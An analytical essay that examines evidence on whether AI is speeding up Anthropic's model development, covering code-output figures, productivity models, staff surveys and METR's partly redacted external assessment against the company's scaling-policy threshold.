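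If readers don't know which impression the lab wants to give, they can learn almost nothing from its silence, even if disclosure would be no burden. A lab can also want to give conflicting impressions at once. For example, it might want investors to see the highest figure that doesn't alarm a regulator. The models also assume that the lab knows what its data mean, but METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

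In *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, Verrecchia (2001) wrote that there was no unifying theory of disclosure, only a collection of "highly stylized" economic models that each explain a small part of it. These models are useful here mainly for showing which facts matter, such as what disclosure would cost and whom the lab is trying to persuade.

Anthropic's redactions are therefore poor evidence of whether its progress is slower or faster than METR reported. Withholding information is more revealing when disclosure would have done the company little harm, as with Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up. Readers can reasonably suspect that the company preferred the impression its vaguer wording gave.

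## What the labs' published productivity figures show

Most of the public figures on AI's role in AI research come from Anthropic's June essay, its September post about measuring AI development, and its October prospectus. Nearly all measure how much of the work Claude does or how much code the company produces. They are good evidence that AI is doing more of Anthropic's work, but much weaker evidence that the company's models are improving faster as a result.

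### How much code Claude writes

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts only code that reached production, and attributes to Claude only the lines that its software can trace to Claude. This measure is conservative because the tracing misses some lines and code that other programs generate automatically counts as not written by Claude, even though no person typed it. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

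The essay also reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but it gives two different baselines. The introduction compares the present with 2021 to 2025, while the body compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. In a July note, Kwa tries to work out what the figure implies for research, using 2021 to 2024 as the baseline. Output per engineer was flat over those four years, so using all four gives the same result as using 2024 alone. Including 2025 lowers the figure, because output rose that year and reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter. If output averaged 1.75 times the old level across 2025, the increase over the five-year baseline would be about sevenfold. The introduction probably just contains a slip, but the same data would show an increase of only 3.2 times if Anthropic had used the last quarter of 2025 as its baseline.

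The "engineers" in the figure also include people with other jobs. Anthropic's chart divides total code by the number of active contributors, meaning anyone who wrote code for the company in the previous twelve months. Salespeople who have started coding with Claude's help would therefore lower the average, unless they write more than the engineers do. Kwa also points out that the figure is a mean. It could rise because a few people run large numbers of agents while most of their colleagues work much as before. The essay came out on June 4, so the figure covers only about the first half of the quarter.

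Anthropic itself says that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

The prospectus contained much larger numbers. Claude was now writing over 90% of the code, according to the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). A summary of the amended filing on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), dates that share to September. It also gives a figure for output per engineer, which was more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

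The share of code written by Claude and the multiple by which output has grown give much of the same information. In 2024 people still wrote almost all of Anthropic's code. If an engineer's output is now 45 times what it was, and people type no more by hand than they used to, then at most 1/45 of the code is handwritten and Claude's share is at least about 98%. For an eightfold rise, the same calculation gives at least 87.5%. Both results fit the published "over 90%" and "more than 80%", so a reader who knows the multiple learns little from the share. The share also has almost no room left to grow.

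The jump from 8 to 45 is harder to explain. Output rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next, and then to 8. Kwa extrapolated the trend to a little over 10 by the end of June. An average above 45 for the third quarter means output grew more than fivefold in about four months. Newer models may have let each engineer run many more agents at once. Anthropic may also have changed what it counts, since the essay refers to code merged per active contributor and accounts of the prospectus refer to code contributed per engineer. Readers would need both definitions to know whether the measure changed. Either way, METR put the rise in Anthropic's pace of progress at only about twofold, so code output doesn't rise in proportion to progress.

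### Tests of Claude's research skills

Two of the June figures come from tests of what Claude can do. Anthropic runs one of these tests on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It can rewrite and time the code repeatedly. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

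Anthropic warns against treating this as a speed-up in real training, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains Claude. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all start from the same code. The comparison shows very fast improvement on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score, the kind of task on which skeptics such as Salvaggio readily accept that models are improving.

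The other test is about judgment. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

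Anthropic selected the 129 cases because the researcher had chosen badly in each one. It also ran the test on 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those. If good and bad choices were equally common in everyday research, a model that won 64% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones would win 42% overall. Anthropic doesn't say in the essay how common each kind is, and it accepts that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of people and models.

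The sample has only 129 cases, so each percentage has a margin of error of more than eight points either way. The 13-point rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The judge may also favor suggestions that resemble its own.

Another of the essay's figures is the success rate of coding sessions, as judged by Claude. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Better models are probably the main cause, but the rate would also rise if staff learned which tasks to hand over and how to describe them.

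The most impressive research result is the April project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. The agents worked far more hours than the people did, but hours at that price are easy to buy. However, the problem suited the agents unusually well because it had a numerical score with a known maximum.

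In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* went beyond single tasks and estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and the figure depends heavily on how that word is defined. For example, if leading a project means doing more than half of the work, an increase in Claude's share from 45% to 55% across many similar projects would switch all of them from human-led to Claude-led, although little had changed in any of them.

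A share of the work is also not the same as a speed-up. If the 26% used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now took none, they could do the rest of their work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

### Why more code is not equally more research

Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a researcher's work and AI makes it eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole job goes

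1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) ≈ 1.54

times as fast. Even instant coding would give only about 1.67.

Kwa gets a much higher answer from the same eightfold figure. The simplest version of the model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one ingredient. If *C* is the amount of code, *R* is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and *β* is the share of time that went on coding before AI, then

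research output = *C*^*β* × *R*^(1−*β*)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 8^*β*. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. That makes *β* 0.5, so output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83.

| Share of time on coding before AI | Amdahl's law, coding 8 times faster | Kwa's formula, 8 times as much code | Amdahl's law, coding 45 times faster | Kwa's formula, 45 times as much code |
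|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.64 | 4.58 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2.83 | 1.96 | 6.71 |

The assumed share of coding time explains part of the difference between 1.54 and 2.83. The rest comes from what researchers do with the time they save. Amdahl's law applies when each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, once coding is fast, researchers spend nearly all their time on the other parts of the research, so they finish only 1.54 times as much research and write only 1.54 times as much code. But Anthropic measured an eightfold rise in total code, not coding speed, and total code couldn't rise that much if each piece of research still needed the same amount.

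In Kwa's formula, extra code remains useful, but each addition is worth less than the last. Researchers therefore keep spending the same share of their time on coding, and total code rises eightfold. The main difference between the two results is whether that extra code is worth anything. The 1.54 figure implies that most of it adds nothing to Anthropic's research, while 2.83 implies that researchers had good reason to produce it instead of spending the time on something else.

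Kwa finds that the uplift barely depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 as the elasticity varies from 0.5 to 2. If code is a poor substitute, people produce eight times as much of it only if AI makes them about 23 times as fast at coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people move most of their time into coding, so a speed-up of less than five is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The two effects almost cancel when the rise in code is close to *e*², or about 7.4.

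That is a coincidence, as Kwa says, and it doesn't hold for the 45-fold rise in the prospectus. For that rise, the same equations give an uplift of about 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 12 at an elasticity of 2. An outsider can therefore infer less about uplift from the amount of code as Anthropic produces more of it.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth what it was before AI, and Kwa gives several reasons why it may not be. AI may speed up unimportant code much more than important code. A version of the model that allows for this gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers' contributions were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI as when they couldn't. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, a figure Kwa calls a "sketchy central estimate", the eightfold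 rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than a factor of about two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors. Most of the later growth must therefore have another cause.

Some of the code would never have been written without AI. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of how the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks this matters more than Kwa allows. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Redwood Research had similarly guessed that engineers' productivity would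 rise less than twofold at a lab where AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code, which biases the estimate down rather than up. If AI makes the rest of the work even 1.3 times as productive, the 2.83 becomes 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which seems reasonable for mid-2026 but could easily be wrong by a point either way. It depends mostly on how much of the new code is useful, which only Anthropic could investigate.

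### What researchers say about their own speed

Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids the problem of valuing code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition is sensible because it excludes charts and side projects that people take on only because AI makes them easy. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

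The fourfold figure had first appeared in April, in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant. It might mean that AI helped as much as if everyone at Anthropic did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Hiring three more people like each employee would also quadruple the available labor, but would be much less useful. Or the figure might mean only that the work employees did would have taken four times as long without AI, even if some of it was hardly worth doing.

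Redwood's own guess, made with low confidence, was that AI helped as much as if everyone worked 1.55 times as fast. It believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If Redwood came to believe the figure was 4, it would shorten its forecast for the arrival of an AI that automates coding from about four years to about 1.3 years.

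The June essay answered some of these objections by explaining what respondents were comparing and referring readers to a later system card for the method. But it gave only the median, which could be 4 whether nearly everyone answered 4 or the answers ranged from 1 to 20.

METR's May criticism concerned a different staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in its February risk report as evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had found that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", a small mistake that readers of the report couldn't have found. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report summarized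 the survey's results and relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field. It recommended bigger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options. Anthropic can find more than a handful of respondents, since it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people (Anthropic, 2025). If it asked its staff the same question every few months, the trend would be informative even if everyone exaggerated, as long as they exaggerated by about the same amount each time.

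People can be badly wrong about their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of almost 1.5. The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown isn't evidence about Claude today, but the misjudgment is still relevant. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor in March, their fourfold gain was really a little under threefold. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI explains part of the developers' error, so Anthropic's staff, who are very experienced with it, may have overestimated by less.

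METR ran a follow-up and found that newer models do speed developers up materially, but it could no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to do them by hand, so the remaining tasks understated the benefit. Many also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task a poor measure of productivity. Randomized trials were the best check on self-reports, but AI has become so useful that METR now calls this kind of trial unreliable. METR's survey in May had to rely on participants' estimates too.

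### From faster researchers to faster progress

Redwood offers a rough way to convert researcher uplift into a pace of progress. It assumes that research depends on labor and on compute for experiments, so that researchers who work *L* times as fast with the same compute make research go *L*^0.55 times as fast. It also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods, while the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The multiple of the old pace is then

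⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

A fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and Redwood's guess of 1.55 makes it about 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood isn't sure of the exponent and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a fourfold uplift makes progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Putting the prospectus's 45-fold figure through Kwa's simple formula and then through Redwood's gives 2.2, close to METR's estimate. The match is probably luck, because varying the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 moves the result from 1.7 to 3.

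Anthropic has used a very different conversion. In its April system card, it estimated that AI would double the pace of progress only if the uplift were about ten times what the company observed, or fortyfold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Redwood found this hard to believe and asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it. The conversion matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If reaching that threshold takes a fortyfold uplift, researchers could become far more productive before the company recognized a dramatic acceleration.

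Anthropic's later estimate makes the April one look wrong. The system card described AI's effect as "well short of" a doubling, but by August Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two. If Anthropic measured the same thing both times, either the uplift grew almost tenfold in four months or a doubling never required nearly that much uplift.

These estimates of AI's overall effect are the only Anthropic figures here that directly address whether AI makes the company's models improve faster. The June essay also cites public evidence on the pace of improvement, but not on its cause. It says that the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had been doubling every four months instead of every seven. The essay's examples don't illustrate this acceleration well. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude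 Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The doubling time therefore rose from 2.7 months in the first year to four months in the second, though three models from one company can't establish a trend in either direction. METR, which runs the measurements, said in its progress report that its set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that models already score too high for it to measure much further improvement.

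Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. If the report is accurate, a lab can hand most of its coding to AI without improving its models any faster, so Anthropic's code figures can't establish acceleration on their own.

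Google's message changed within weeks. In an interview published on November 29, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps build its successors. His statement and the October report can both be true, since AI could contribute a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed, or its effect could have grown after the report. But the report deserves more weight than an interview remark because it came with measurements.

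OpenAI's closest equivalent seems to be the perplexity curve that Pachocki published in November. It shows how much OpenAI's models have improved, but not how much of the research AI did or how much it sped up the researchers.

| Published figure | The claim it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code (over 80%, then over 90%) | AI does more of the lab's work | Covers only coding |
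| Claude leads 26% of research and development | AI does more of the lab's work | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Training-code test (3 to 52 times) and next-step test (51% to 64%) | AI could do more of the lab's work | Artificial task; hand-picked moments |
| Code per engineer (8 times, then over 45 times) | AI does more of the work; researchers may get more done | Unknown value of the extra code |
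| Staff poll (about 4 times the output) | Researchers get more done | Self-reports, which can be far too high |
| Anthropic's estimate of a speed-up below two | Models improve faster because of AI | Imprecise in public, with evidence that outsiders can't check |
| Google DeepMind's steady capability index | Models improve faster because of AI (evidence against) | Also a company's report about itself |

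None of these figures is direct evidence of whether catastrophe is closer. Anthropic's September post includes a more relevant measure of how well the company can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do. Oversight matters because a lab whose agents write 45 times as much code as its engineers once did is in much more danger if nobody is checking the agents.

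## What METR found at Anthropic and what readers cannot check

METR's assessment is the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's figures. Chan and Huamani report that METR focused on whether the capabilities of Anthropic's internal models were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Readers can examine a fair part of the evidence for METR's answer to the first question, but much less of the evidence for its answer to the second.

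### How METR worked, and on what terms

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, for a total of roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also mentions metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's performance.

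Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected to see, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models and was not given the chance. It analyzed Anthropic's benchmark scores but didn't reproduce them, so anyone who accepts METR's figures is also trusting Anthropic to have run the tests properly and handed over all the relevant results. There is no sign that Anthropic failed to do so, and it would be difficult to fake scores, compute records and staff recollections that all agreed. A subtler problem would be harder to notice from records, such as a lab working harder to get good scores from its newer models than it did from its older ones.

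METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic decided which non-public information METR could publish. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material, in line with the approach to transparency in METR's October 14 statement on how it assesses risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and the notes in its text describe every redaction that mattered for its conclusions.

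An earlier review had worse terms. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it entirely, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

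A veto makes even published reviews harder to interpret, because readers see only the ones the company was willing to tolerate and can't know whether there were others. Anthropic redacted nothing in October and a great deal in November, but the November terms were still better for readers in this respect because METR could publish conclusions that Anthropic might dislike and could say that evidence was missing.

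### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR estimates that progress is twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Most of METR's team agreed with it, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. At those rates, a year would bring as much progress as just under sixteen months or three years at the old pace.

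The main evidence METR could publish is a trend in scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence that Anthropic redacted | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
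| AECI, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval makes the result look more precise than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include in the trend. It also doesn't reflect how the result changes under different assumptions about task difficulty, most of which METR said fit the data about equally well. Those results range from 1.1, which would hardly be an acceleration, to 2.9. A reader with only the AECI scores should therefore take that range more seriously than the interval.

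Assumptions about difficulty matter because an index has to convert test scores into a measure of ability. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 80% to 90%. If the remaining tasks are only slightly harder than the others, a small gain in ability would be enough. If they are much harder, the same ten points imply a large gain. One common design assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

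Under this formula, moving from 50% to 51% on tasks of equal difficulty requires a gain in ability of 0.04, but moving from 97% to 98% requires a gain of about 0.42. A one-point error near the top of a test therefore distorts the ability estimate about ten times as much as the same error in the middle. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The newest models score near the top, and the estimate of recent acceleration depends on them.

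The fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models is also hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's figures may have understated how fast its models improved in earlier years, making the recent pace look faster, in which case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would favor 1.9 because other labs' models would be a poor guide to how much Anthropic's have improved.

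Anthropic's progress might also have jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, then gained 19 in the year to October 2026. The pace might have risen to 19 points a year and stayed there, or one unusually good model might have added 9 points in April on top of the usual 10. Both explanations fit the total for the year, but the models would have gained 9.5 points between April and October if the pace had risen, and only 5 if there had been a single jump.

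The newest models are therefore the most informative, and outsiders couldn't use some of them. Mowshowitz writes that the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave the acceleration as about 1.7, and that adding more recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. The extra models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. The chart of AECI scores that Mowshowitz reproduces includes unreleased models, so readers can fit a trend to it, but they can't check how Anthropic obtained the scores.

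METR's overall estimate of 2 is close to the AECI estimate of 1.9, but it also draws on the redacted evidence. That evidence could have narrowed the uncertainty a lot or very little. METR is willing to accept anything from 1.3 to 3, which suggests that the evidence narrowed the uncertainty only somewhat.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Estimating AI's contribution requires deciding how its effect combines with the effects of other factors.

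If the effects add, a doubled pace is the old pace plus a gain of the same size, and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain. With AI's help alone, the pace would be

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old one. If the effects multiply, AI and the other factors each scale the pace by some amount. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI, measured on a logarithmic scale, gives an AI contribution of

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

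and the other factors contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The two methods give similar answers for METR's main estimate, but the uncertainty about the pace carries over to the AI contribution.

| Overall pace | AI contribution if effects add | AI contribution if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 2 times | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 times | 2.60 | 2.41 |

If AI accounts for only half of a doubling, its contribution is 1.5 or 1.41.

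METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main reason for the faster pace by October 2026. This could easily be right, because a new training method might bring quick gains that then run out while AI does more of the research. But the pace would stay roughly doubled throughout only if the effect of the other factors faded about as fast as the effect of AI grew.

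In a response to METR's report on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation: Anthropic's acceleration might be a late gain from reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but they did in late 2025, and the change is visible in public benchmark scores. So each lab's pace seems to have doubled once, at different times.

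If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect OpenAI, which also has capable coding agents, to have sped up a second time. By nostalgebraist's reading, public scores don't show a second speedup, although they miss whatever OpenAI has kept internal. Google DeepMind's report of a steady pace in October also fits this explanation better than METR's. But this explanation mainly covers late 2025, when METR agrees that other factors mattered. It does less to explain why progress was still fast a year later.

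METR found that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but this alone doesn't refute nostalgebraist, because a lab can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster. METR saw figures for training compute in each domain, so it was in a much better position than outsiders to look for such a shift.

The interviews offer some support for METR's view. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some experiments used not to be worth a day or two of implementation work, but that staff now test many more with AI's help. AI could plausibly speed up progress this way, but the researcher's account doesn't establish how much of the speed-up this explains, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on that.

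Outsiders can also ask whether researchers have sped up enough to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster algorithms would have to improve. If better algorithms and more training compute normally each provide half of progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If algorithms normally provide two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

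Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of how much work researchers do, so improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast would take 4 to 9 times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more work. Cotra guesses that the necessary researcher uplift is now about tenfold, close to the twelvefold average in Anthropic's Slack polls.

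That agreement only weakly supports METR's figure, because both numbers are very rough. Kwa estimated from code output that uplift was about 2.5 in mid-2026. Redwood's conversion turns that into a pace of roughly 1.4 times the old one, well below the AI contribution that METR's figures imply. Kwa's estimate and METR's figures are consistent if uplift grew very quickly over the summer, as the jump in code output might suggest. Otherwise, either the conversions are wrong or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

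Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI are redacted. Of METR's main conclusions, this one bears most directly on the warning about recursive self-improvement, and the public evidence falls well short of ruling out other explanations.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

A difference between 1.8 and 2 would hardly matter if Anthropic's policy did not treat a doubling as a warning sign. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

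1. it observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research;
2. this is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the August risk report. That is 1.5% short of a doubling, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public version said "not yet by a factor of 2", and anyone who read only that version would probably have thought the threshold was some way off.

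METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July 15 models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report, went further the next day and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

These positions are closer than they sound, and much of the disagreement comes from the policy's wording. The first problem with Cotra's reading is the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a nineteen-month period, but Cotra describes that period as the previous twelve months. Under the policy, the baseline should be the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If the fastest sustained rate were 15% higher than the average over METR's baseline, an acceleration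 of 2 would be only 1.74 by the policy's measure.

METR's main estimate also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. If models are improving more slowly at messier work, which METR thinks is possible, the overall multiple is lower than that estimate.

Other parts of the wording favor Cotra. It is enough for Anthropic to expect a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one. Its forecasts for future models could therefore decide the matter, but METR could not describe them publicly.

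Whether METR's figures meet the policy's requirement also depends on how much of the acceleration AI must cause. If AI must double the pace on its own, the figures fall short, because they imply that AI alone raised it to 1.7 or 1.8 times the old pace. With AI causing 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to double it if the effects add, or nearly 2.4 times if they multiply. But as Cotra summarizes the policy, the overall pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible explanation. METR's estimates for October come close to meeting that requirement, subject to the doubts about the baseline.

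In July, nobody could have determined whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1. Even for October, treating METR's AECI interval as a range of probabilities gives only a very rough estimate, about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. An early-warning threshold is useful only if a lab acts before it has proof, because with measurements this imprecise, proof might come a year late. A 40% chance that the threshold has been crossed seems a good enough reason to take the precautions.

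In May, METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report, which dealt with the danger of AI automating research. METR thought the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before automating all of it. METR's November findings describe roughly that situation. AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

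### What Anthropic left out

Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe publicly: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These gaps affect some of METR's conclusions more than others.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The trend, and how METR's choices affect it | Anthropic's test results |
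| The overall pace has about doubled | The AECI part of the case | The intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Faster growth in training compute isn't the cause | The stated conclusion | The compute figures |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Some interview evidence and the staff polls | Most of METR's reasons |
| No bottleneck is holding progress back | The stated conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |
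| The public risk report understated the acceleration | The public wording, the lines METR quoted from the private version, and the 1.97 | The rest of the private version |

The first conclusion is the easiest to check. The last is nearly as easy, because readers can compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. The conclusions about causes and bottlenecks are the hardest to check, and they matter most for a forecast. If a better training method caused most of the acceleration, the acceleration may not last. If AI caused it and there are no bottlenecks, progress could keep speeding up as the models improve. Readers who accept every published number could therefore still make completely different forecasts for 2027.

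Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to make public. That reading is reasonable, since METR says most of its best evidence was redacted. But much of that evidence is ambiguous, so seeing it might not remove readers' doubts.

METR doesn't publish separate acceleration figures for each stage of training, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would have helped test nostalgebraist's objection. A late gain from reasoning models would be a more likely explanation if nearly all of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, and a less likely one if pretraining had sped up just as much.

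METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this part of the work midway. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, though it presumably knew roughly what METR would find. Readers would have learned little from the check about the pace of progress, but a good deal about Anthropic's response to it. A lab that warns of losing control of AI, and says it is moving more carefully as a result, might be expected to put a larger share of its compute into safety.

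### How far to trust METR
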